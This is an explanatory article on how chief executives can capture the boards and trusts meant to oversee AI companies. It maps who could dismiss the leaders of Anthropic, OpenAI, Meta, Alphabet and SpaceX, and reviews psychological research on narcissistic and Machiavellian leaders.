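# How executives capture AI organisations, and how boards can prevent it

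## What leadership capture is and how it differs from strong leadership

Leadership capture happens when one person, or a small circle around that person, gains so much control of an organisation that its formal overseers (directors in a company, trustees in a trust) can no longer check it in practice. The overseers usually keep their seats and legal powers but lose the ability to use those powers. A leader can gain this control through persuasion, deception, bargaining with people the organisation cannot do without, or changing the organisation's rules.

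Interest in the subject grew after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both adopted unusual governance structures to protect their missions from pressure to make a profit. Whether those structures can restrain the people who run the companies is now a practical question for their directors, investors and regulators.

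An outsider can test for capture by asking whether the people charged with oversight can learn the truth about the organisation, say no to the leader and make the refusal hold, and remove the leader without doing the organisation more harm than it could bear. No court filing will settle the matter, because capture is not a legal category. The three abilities depend on one another. Directors who do not know what is going on have no reason to refuse anything, and their refusals carry little weight when everyone knows they could never dismiss the leader. A lasting failure of any one ability is therefore enough to count as capture, provided that the organisation's own rules gave the overseers that power.

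### Who does what in a company

Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors. Officers, led by the chief executive, run the business from day to day. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, removal requires cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

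Shareholders cannot normally dismiss the chief executive. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders tried to do so by written consent. The Delaware court held the consent ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers. Unhappy shareholders therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them. Venture capital firms gain more direct influence by demanding board seats in return for their money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual start-up as one in which the investors hold most of the votes, control the board and through it influence who joins and leaves senior management. Lawyers use the term "control rights" for the powers to appoint and remove directors and executives, vote shares, and change the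 organisation's rules.

A director is a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning, a publisher of course texts, defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), the standard international guidance, divides the fiduciary duty in two. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and to act diligently and in good faith. Directors owe the duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even when a single controlling owner put them on the board. Delaware law also protects directors from liability when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Part-time directors could not do their work without this protection, but it means a director can meet every legal duty and still know only what the chief executive chose to pass on.

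A nonprofit has no shareholders. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A nonprofit that controls a commercial company has roughly the role that shareholders would have, and it chooses the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI's commercial arm. However, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so to a large extent the same people oversee themselves.

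Both companies' commercial arms are public benefit corporations. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider workers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. In July 2026 a Delaware court confirmed how much room this leaves them by holding that a student-loan company's board had no duty to get the best price when it let two lenders raise their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders had sued because the board had not pursued that price, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery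 Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

This legal form is not a safeguard against capture. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed, can sue over how directors balance competing interests. The court will uphold any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement might approve. A captured board may well be neither informed nor disinterested, and could lose that protection, but only if a shareholder with a large enough stake chose to sue.

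### Applying the test

The OECD's principles cover the same abilities, although the OECD did not write them with capture in mind. It recommends that boards act "on a fully informed basis", exercise independent judgement, and select, oversee and, when necessary, replace the chief executive.

A chief executive always knows more than the directors do, which is normal. It becomes a problem when the executive also decides what the directors can find out. An outsider should therefore ask whether directors can reach staff, lawyers and auditors without going through the executive. The OECD, for instance, recommends that the internal auditor have direct access to the board.

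Unanimous votes are weak evidence of whether a board can refuse an executive, because the directors may simply have agreed. A past refusal that was not reversed is much better evidence. If there is none, one can look at who has the final say on an important decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the nonprofit has authority to halt the release. Stokel-Walker points out that having such authority is different from using it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that he could find no explicit rule in Anthropic's share prospectus requiring release decisions to go to the board.

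Removal is the hardest part to judge from outside. The charter shows who may dismiss the leader, but it is harder to tell who would resign in protest, which investors or suppliers would pull back, and whether anyone is ready to take over. Losing a good chief executive always harms the organisation, so "bearable" can only mean that it could go on doing its work afterwards, and people will disagree about that in any real case. A credible threat to resign or withdraw support may stop a board from acting, even if nobody would have carried it out.

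An outsider will often get only part of an answer. As the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

### Persuasion, charisma and manipulation

Strong leaders persuade people, and companies need them to. The Irish Times' *Are directors of founder-led companies being set up to fail?* (2024) calls founders' drive and boldness essential in a business's early stages, but warns that relying too heavily on one person without checks leads to more risk-taking and poor decisions. A board that has the facts and hears the argument is still in control, even if it sides with its chief executive nine times out of ten.

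In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined charisma more exactly than the everyday sense of charm. He treated it as one of three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey a set of rules, and obey a person only within the limits of that person's office. Under traditional authority, they obey a ruler whom custom has put in place. Under charismatic authority, they obey someone because they believe that person has exceptional qualities. Weber did not care whether the qualities were real, since what counts is how the followers see the leader. He put prophets and war heroes in the same class as a religious founder who, he thought, might have been a swindler. An awkward, mumbling engineer has charisma in this sense if the staff are convinced that nobody else can lead them to the goal.

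On paper, a company runs on legal authority, in which the board confers an office and can take it away. But if staff obey the person rather than the office, a chief executive keeps their authority over staff even after the board dismisses them. Weber also thought that charisma fades when a leader goes too long without success. This suggests that a charismatic chief executive is hardest to remove while results are good, which is also when directors have the least reason to look closely. Staff devotion makes removal harder but is not capture in itself, since the same leader may tell the board everything and accept its refusals. Weber noted that his pure types of authority seldom occur in history, and most founders presumably hold a mixture of legal and charismatic authority.

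Manipulation is a different charge, and philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places it between rational persuasion and coercion and reviews several definitions. Some writers define it as hidden influence, but most people would call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Others define it as trickery that leads the target into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason for acting, but peer pressure need not involve a trick. A third group therefore counts pressure as manipulation when it falls short of force.

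For judging a leader's conduct towards a board, a narrower definition of manipulation works better: influence that works by hiding or distorting what the other person would want to know. A board can investigate this by comparing what the executive knew with what the executive told them. The definition leaves out open pressure, which a full theory of manipulation would need to include, but a board can still find pressure on directors by asking whether they are able to refuse the executive and dismiss them. Charm alone does not count as manipulation, but a true statement can. For example, a chief executive manipulates the board by reporting that a product passed nine safety tests without mentioning the tenth.

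### Founder control and boardroom quarrels

Some founders hold so many votes that nobody can remove them, and the law allows it. Delaware law treats a person as a controlling stockholder if they have a majority of the votes, the right to name a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority that gives equivalent power. The OECD asks companies to disclose such arrangements so that investors can judge them before buying. Investors who buy anyway know that they cannot remove the founder, so they have not been deprived of a power they were promised.

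Control becomes capture when an organisation promised a check, such as a nonprofit parent or a body of independent trustees, and that check has stopped working. It also becomes capture when a controlling founder misleads the directors, who still owe their loyalty to the company as a whole. One may also object to lawful founder control because people outside the company bear its risks without having agreed to the terms. That objection is to what the law permits, and a board that raises it should not present it as a finding of capture.

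Boardroom conflict is easily mistaken for capture, because a leader can get their way against opposition in both. Directors and executives fall out over strategy, money and pace, or because they dislike each other. Even when the dispute is bitter, governance has worked if the directors had the facts and the losing side accepted the vote.

Directors can also be at fault. In a paper that Governance Intelligence reported on in May 2026, Fried and Reiter argue that critics of OpenAI and Anthropic have worried too much about commercial drift and too little about insulated directors who overreach and damage both the investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker whose independent board arrangement with its owner, Unilever, broke down. A chief executive who survives an attack by a foolish board may have saved the company. The test is whether the overseers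 could still act afterwards, not who was right, because a leader who was right can still leave behind a board that will never dare to challenge them again.

### Why AI companies raise the stakes

Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and Fan and Nguyen describe a closed world in which venture firms and large technology companies hold interwoven stakes in them. If one of these companies slips out of its overseers' control, the public has few others to turn to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* lists possible harms ranging from bias and disinformation to the loss of human control over superintelligent systems. The chapter acknowledges that the last may sound far-fetched but treats the rest as serious enough without it. A great deal of money is also at stake. The chapter reports that the price at which OpenAI's employees could sell their shares valued the company at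 $80 billion in early 2024, up from $29 billion the year before.

These companies also depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on computing power that only a few suppliers can provide. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A leader who has the researchers' loyalty and the supplier's confidence therefore has power beyond what the company's charter grants.

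Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Outsiders cannot audit this mission as they would accounts, so it also depends heavily on trust in particular people. Frazier called the choice of the five trustees meant to guard it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped choose the first of them. These are reasons to think that capture would do more damage at an AI company than at most others, though they do not show that it happens there more often.

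### The rival view: money and competition

Many observers think that talk of capture turns an economic problem into a story about personalities. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the most developed case for this view. It builds on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's argument that public companies shed their social commitments over time because boards fear takeovers and wrongly believe that they must maximise profit. The chapter adapts the idea to private AI companies, whose researchers and computing suppliers can demand high pay because they are scarce. Start-ups have little cash and can't borrow much from banks, so they pay in equity. This gives staff and suppliers an owner's interest in profit, and unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". On this account, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft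 would have fought the dismissal of any chief executive whose departure threatened the value of their stakes. Time magazine likewise stresses that the staff who pressed for Altman's return held valuable equity.

Brookings' *Researchers united* also calls for attention to shift from chief executives to the people who build the systems, but it is more hopeful about what those people could do. It argues that they could organise, win a seat on the board and press for better ways of evaluating models. Their power to walk out can protect a leader, but it could also restrain one, depending on whom they back.

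The economic account explains well why removing an executive costs so much, although the chapter states that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is only speculation. It explains much less about whether directors learn the truth. Equity gives an executive a motive to keep bad news from the board, but many executives with equity still report it. Whether they do depends partly on their character and partly on how the board gets its information. Financial pressures also come partly from inside the company, since a chief executive has a large say in who gets shares and which suppliers the company comes to depend on.

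The disagreement matters most for remedies. Someone who blames the leader will choose the next one more carefully, while the chapter proposes changing how AI companies raise money and pay people, for example by tying share awards to safety results or by borrowing from socially minded lenders to pay staff in cash. Whichever account is right, staff with less equity at risk would have less reason to fight a leader's dismissal. The chapter acknowledges that safety results are hard to measure and that few such lenders exist.

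## Finding out who can appoint and remove the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss a Delaware company's chief executive, so finding out who could do it means finding out who controls the board, and then who controls those people. Directors should do this before they have any quarrel with the chief executive, because anyone who starts asking during a dispute will seem to be plotting.

### Drawing the map

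For a listed American company, most of the evidence is in the prospectus or yearly proxy statement and in the charter and bylaws filed with them, all free on EDGAR, the securities regulator's public database. Private companies disclose much less. Their charters are on file with the state, but investors often sign separate voting agreements that can oblige them to support particular candidates, and outsiders rarely see these agreements.

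The mapping takes five steps:

1. List every seat on the board, including the empty ones. Beside each, write who fills it, who can remove its holder, when the term ends and whether anyone else must approve the choice. Note who can call a board meeting.
2. List every class of shares, how many votes it carries and on what. If a trust or company holds the shares, find out how its members decide, and write down their names.
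3. Find out who can change the charter, the bylaws, the size of the board and any trust or voting agreement. A group that can add two seats to a seven-member board and fill them can overturn a four-to-three majority without removing anybody.
4. List the people and firms that could stop the company working whether or not they have votes: key staff, cloud and chip suppliers, lenders, and customers who bring in a large share of revenue. Note what each could withdraw, how soon, and whether its contract allows it.
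5. Look for the smallest group that could remove the chief executive and the smallest that could prevent it.

The last step is to count the votes needed to dismiss the chief executive. By default, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If seven directors attend, a dismissal needs four votes, and it takes four directors to prevent it. If six attend, a dismissal still needs four votes but three directors can prevent it, so an empty seat tends to help the chief executive.

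The count then has to be repeated for the people who can replace directors, because they may be able to remove those who are blocking a dismissal. It also helps to note roughly how long each route would take. Four willing directors can act in one meeting, but electing new directors may take weeks, and in that time the chief executive will probably hear of it and start calling staff and investors.

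### Anthropic's shares and board seats

Anthropic, which began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, is a good case for trying out the method because its structure is unusually complicated. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share on general shareholder matters, together 49.9% of the total | Yes |
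| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which fills three of the seven board seats, so they can win all three alone. The trust fills the other four. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's board majority as if they were shares of one total.

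Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September. Its report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, says that two of the three directors whom the shareholders elect are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. The draft did not name the third. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed the trust's directors on 7 October as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

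The listing also changed who fills the third shareholder seat. Under the earlier charter, according to loops, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors who held voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders now have the majority in the vote for all three seats, so outside investors have lost the one seat they could fill by themselves. The founders' special share was a late addition. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter from Legal 500, compares the seven drafts that Anthropic filed and finds no such share in the first draft, which left control with the trust.

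### How the founders cast their votes

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of the seven therefore control 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

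Dario Amodei can't direct the Class F share alone. Even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders to agree. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Public investors could then decide the matter, although the founders' own Class A shares would also count.

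Those holdings are worth a lot of money but are a small fraction of the company. Financial Express reports that each founder has between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including some options and, for Dario Amodei, shares that he votes on behalf of others. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identifies these others as two charities. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders together have about a tenth. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the 50.1%.

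Reuters contrasted this arrangement with SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. Seven votes are harder to capture than one, but two of the seven voters are siblings, and the group has stayed united since leaving OpenAI together in 2020. The rule restrains the chief executive only if some of the others would vote against him, and there is no public record that any of them has. Anthropic answers in its prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

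### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

The founders' majority fills only three of the seven board seats, so it does not by itself let them dismiss Dario Amodei or keep him in office. The trust cannot dismiss him either. As NDTV Profit explains, it can only elect and remove its own directors, who form the majority of the board. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

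On a full board, the trust's four directors, voting together, are the smallest group that can remove the chief executive. They could also appoint his successor. They don't need anyone from Founder LLC, but they should make sure the bylaws let them call a meeting without the chair, because she is the chief executive's sister.

If the four were unwilling, the trustees could replace them. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. If they choose directors the same way, three trustees could replace enough of the board to have the chief executive dismissed. This would be slower than a vote by the existing directors and much harder to keep secret.

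On a full board, the three directors elected by the general vote could prevent a dismissal only if one of the trust's four directors joined them or abstained. The trustees could then remove that director. Two trustees could block any majority decision by the trustees while only four are serving, but three would be needed once the fifth place is filled.

Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could withhold it and leave the trust with three directors against three, too few to dismiss anyone if all six attend. Anyone working out who controls the company should find out who holds this power before relying on the trust's majority.

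The board was in roughly this position for much of 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, asked whether it really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda". On 14 April Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority. Kreps left in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. So for at least four months the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board, but its directors did not make up a majority. The other three directors could have blocked a dismissal by attending and not voting for it.

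The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties on the board, except where he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have used this power to save his own job, but he wouldn't have needed to, because a tied motion fails. The power would have mattered a good deal for other decisions. The current charter should show whether the rule survived the listing.

### Who could overrule the trust

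A map of who controls Anthropic needs to include the people who can change the trust's powers, as well as the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It calls this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that still counted the investors' power to end the arrangement as an advantage over OpenAI's structure.

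Both accounts describe Anthropic before it listed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the new prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, everyone who can overrule the trust works at the company it is supposed to watch. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

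Changing the structure would still be hard. Stokel-Walker describes any change as needing substantial agreement from several parties, and it is hard to get thousands of employees to agree. But a chief executive who had the support of the founders and most of the staff could threaten to change it, and the trustees would have to take the threat seriously. The exact thresholds in the charter and the trust agreement are therefore as important as the number of seats the trust can fill.

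### What happens when founders leave

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause". Lichtenberg notes, however, that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still keep a say over the Class F share. This matters because all seven founders have pledged to give away 80%.

As founders leave, fewer votes are needed for a majority: four when six or seven founders remain, three when four or five remain, and two when three remain. The special share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The company then enters a 450-day transition, after which it takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. While three founders remain, two of them could therefore control the general vote for years without triggering the clause.

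From then on, the Class A shareholders alone would elect the three directors, and the trust would keep its four. The employees' Class E shares expire when the founders' share does. Anthropic would also move to staggered terms for directors, according to a Reuters report (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Staggered terms normally rule out removal without cause, so public shareholders would gain the vote but could replace directors only gradually. The trust would gain most from the change, because its strongest internal rival would be gone.

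### Suppliers, lenders and staff

After the listing, and before the underwriters took up their extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N stock, so neither can vote on directors. They matter more as suppliers. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses what it has ordered.

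Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it or invest in it. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, another $10 billion of conditional financing remained after Google bought $10 billion of shares. The chipmaker AMD will invest up to a further $2.5 billion as Anthropic receives and installs its chips.

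Anthropic can resist such pressure better than most start-ups. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, against roughly $71 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September. If the directors dismissed the chief executive, the company would probably not run out of money before they found another. Suppliers would also lose a lot by cutting off so large a customer. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not mean anyone has used them to pressure the company.

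Directors should still read the contracts for any clause that a change of chief executive would trigger, and ask the finance team which payments a lender could lawfully delay during a crisis. Both are more useful than guessing whether Google or Amazon likes the chief executive.

Staff have a small formal say through the Class E shares, and much more informal influence because they can resign. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff quickly organised behind their dismissed chief executive. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. A board does not need to keep all of them to survive dismissing a chief executive, but it should know which few dozen it could not quickly replace, and who they are loyal to.

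### How independent the trust is

Critics of Anthropic fairly point out that the company chose the first trustees, with the founders' involvement, and that those trustees and their successors have chosen every trustee since. People tend to appoint successors they trust, so the founders' influence could continue after the first trustees leave. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees also had to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, so the chief executive could comment on the choice of people who might one day need to remove him.

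Morley and colleagues compare the self-appointing trust to the board of a hospital or similar nonprofit, and present the duty to consult as a form of accountability. They were Anthropic's outside counsel, and Berger and Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, also advised on the listing. The comparison is still reasonable, because somebody has to choose the first members of any new body, and the alternatives, such as letting investors choose, have their own problems.

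The current trustees appear to be independent of the founders. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest appointment. All four have careers that don't depend on Anthropic, and trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in it. But they serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' votes to stay on, so a trustee who wanted a confrontation that the others did not want could soon lose their seat.

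The nominating committee is harder to defend. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic uses the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees choose most of the directors who could dismiss him, and they must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. She therefore gets early warning of any change among the trustees.

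Advance notice of an appointment does not let the founder who chairs the board block it, and as chair she would presumably hear of it soon enough anyway. Anthropic also has a majority of independent directors, a lead independent director, and audit and compensation committees made up entirely of independent members. But its exemption from Nasdaq's usual committee rules is optional. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, the company qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The trust exists to check the founders, yet its power to elect that majority has also allowed one of them to sit on a committee from which the usual rules would exclude her. Anthropic would lose little by giving up the exemption, and doing so would answer the criticism better than any statement about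 the founders' character.

Four days before the public filing, the Wall Street Journal also called the trust opaque and reported that it had terms Anthropic had not disclosed and could block important decisions. The article appeared in German in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The earlier charter suggests that this power was weaker than a veto. As loops reads it, the trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could then try to stop them through its directors. If those directors disagreed with the trustees, the trustees would have to replace them before the action went ahead.

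### SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI

Founder control is common among technology companies that list in the United States. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The table covers the same questions for four companies that develop advanced AI, including SpaceX, which now contains Musk's AI company xAI.

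| Company | Who controls the board | Smallest group able to change the chief executive | What to check in the latest filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Shareholders elect it; the 2026 listing concentrated power with Elon Musk | In practice, probably Musk alone | Musk's share of the votes, and any special rule on removing him |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry a majority of the votes | A majority of directors, but Zuckerberg could then replace them | The effect of the new non-voting stock, and the lawsuit over it |
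| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held just over half the votes between them | A majority of directors, or Page and Brin together by changing the board | Whether the two founders still hold more than half |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | A majority of the company's directors, or of the foundation's by changing the company's board | How many people sit on both boards |

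Meta shows why the map needs separate entries for the power to dismiss a chief executive and the power to make the dismissal last. Its directors could lawfully vote Zuckerberg out as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to elect directors who would bring him back. In October 2026 Meta announced a dividend of non-voting Class C stock, which Zuckerberg could sell to reduce his financial stake in the company without losing control. A stockholder challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery within a week. Legal 500 expects Meta to fare better than the internet company Cloudflare because Zuckerberg already had control, while Cloudflare's founders tried to add it seven years after listing.

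Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no shareholders of its own. Alphabet's management can replace its head as it would any other senior manager. That makes the head less likely to capture the laboratory, but it leaves outsiders with no separate board to appeal to. Alphabet's two founders together have the power to change the parent company's leadership, but neither has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed, the remaining shareholders would decide between them.

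OpenAI's foundation holds only 26% of the company's shares, but its power over the company's board does not depend on that shareholding. On paper, this means both the foundation's board and the company's board could act against a chief executive, but they share so many members that anyone mapping control should count people rather than seats. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. They are well placed to raise an alarm, but they could not remove anyone without persuading directors who also serve alongside the chief executive.

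## Choosing a leader: what research says about charm, narcissism and deceit

A board that can appoint a chief executive still has to work out whom to trust with the job. Directors often decide after a few conversations with each finalist and some calls to referees the finalist chose. This favours people who make a strong first impression.

Psychologists have spent decades studying leaders with a few particular traits. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and want admiration. People with psychopathic tendencies are bold and impulsive, and have little sympathy for others. Machiavellian people expect the worst of everyone and treat deceit as a sensible precaution. In this research the traits are matters of degree and fall short of a mental disorder, so a "narcissistic manager" is usually someone who scored higher than most on a questionnaire.

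### Why people who impress get chosen

Researchers measure whether people get picked as leaders separately from how well they do the job. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 54 samples to see how narcissism relates to each. Its correlation with being seen as a leader was small, at .16 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That figure comes from 18 samples and 3,131 people, most of them undergraduates, often in group discussions where nobody was in charge. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average narcissism would also be above average at being seen as a leader, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

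The advantage seems to wear off. The correlation was .18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer, although the second figure is based on only five samples and the margins of error overlap. Grijalva and colleagues describe an earlier study of discussion groups in which members at first found the narcissists confident and entertaining, but after several weeks thought them hostile and arrogant. In another study, independent experts still singled out the narcissists as leaders despite having at least 20 hours of training in rating people. Few directors have had that much training, and most spend less than a week in total with an outside candidate.

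Extraversion probably explains the whole link between narcissism and being picked as leader. Narcissism correlates .55 with extraversion, which correlates .33 with being picked. Multiplying the two gives .18, slightly more than the observed .16. So people seem to choose leaders for their energy and assertiveness, and some of the people they choose are narcissists. A board can't solve this by avoiding outgoing candidates, because it would turn away many good ones.

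Some candidates are also better than others at working out what an audience wants, which psychologists call self-monitoring. Lei et al. (2023) pooled studies of it and found that high self-monitors tend to get higher leadership ratings in general, but usually not from their subordinates. One plausible reason is that subordinates also see leaders when they have no one to impress.

### How they perform once they have the job

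Grijalva and colleagues found almost no relation between narcissism and leaders' performance, with a correlation of .03 across 32 samples and 5,593 people. When leaders rated their own performance, the correlation rose to .29. Leaders with moderate narcissism did better than those with very little or a great deal, a pattern that the near-zero correlation doesn't show. Many of the samples came from Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells personality tests and employed one of the researchers, though a result this close to zero does little to promote testing.

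The evidence on chief executives is no clearer. Honsová et al. combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the link between narcissism and company performance depended on how researchers measured narcissism. The link was weak or negative when executives filled in questionnaires about themselves, and small but positive when other people rated them. Indirect measures, such as the size of an executive's signature, gave inconsistent results. Honsová concludes that there is still no easily accessible and reliable way to measure narcissism in top managers (*Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, Prague University of Economics and Business).

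Researchers who read board transcripts from 88 companies found that narcissistic chief executives tend to keep discussions of risk positive in tone (Fortune, 2024). They judged narcissism by the prominence of the executive's name and photograph in company publications, and by the gap in pay between the executive and the next in line. But a chief executive who already dominates the board can probably get both the publicity and the pay without being a narcissist, which casts doubt on the finding.

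Psychopathic tendencies matter less than newspaper headlines suggest. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that these tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with effectiveness. The clearest result was a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, the ability to inspire and develop staff. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, while women with them were rated less effective. Directors could ask whether they are excusing conduct in a man that they would hold against a woman.

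The parts of psychopathy also differ in how strongly they correlate with leadership. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, reports a correlation of .13 between the total psychopathy score and the number of leadership posts a person had held. The correlation was .15 for the bold, dominant part of the trait but only .05 for coldheartedness. Boldness can be useful in a chief executive. However, Roth and Klehe (2025) pooled data on 49,350 people in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* and, according to PsyPost, found that psychopathic traits went with worse job performance and more harmful behaviour at work.

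Machiavellian leaders are harder for a board to notice. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, describes an analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé of 163 samples covering 510,925 people. Such leaders were no less likely than others to reach senior posts or to get good ratings from their bosses, but their staff reported more abuse and burnout. The trait accounted for nearly half of the variation in how staff rated their relationship with the leader. A link this strong may be inflated, because people who dislike a boss may mark the boss down on everything. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* found signs of this. The overall correlation between a leader's narcissism and destructive behaviour was .44, and it was stronger where the same followers had rated both.

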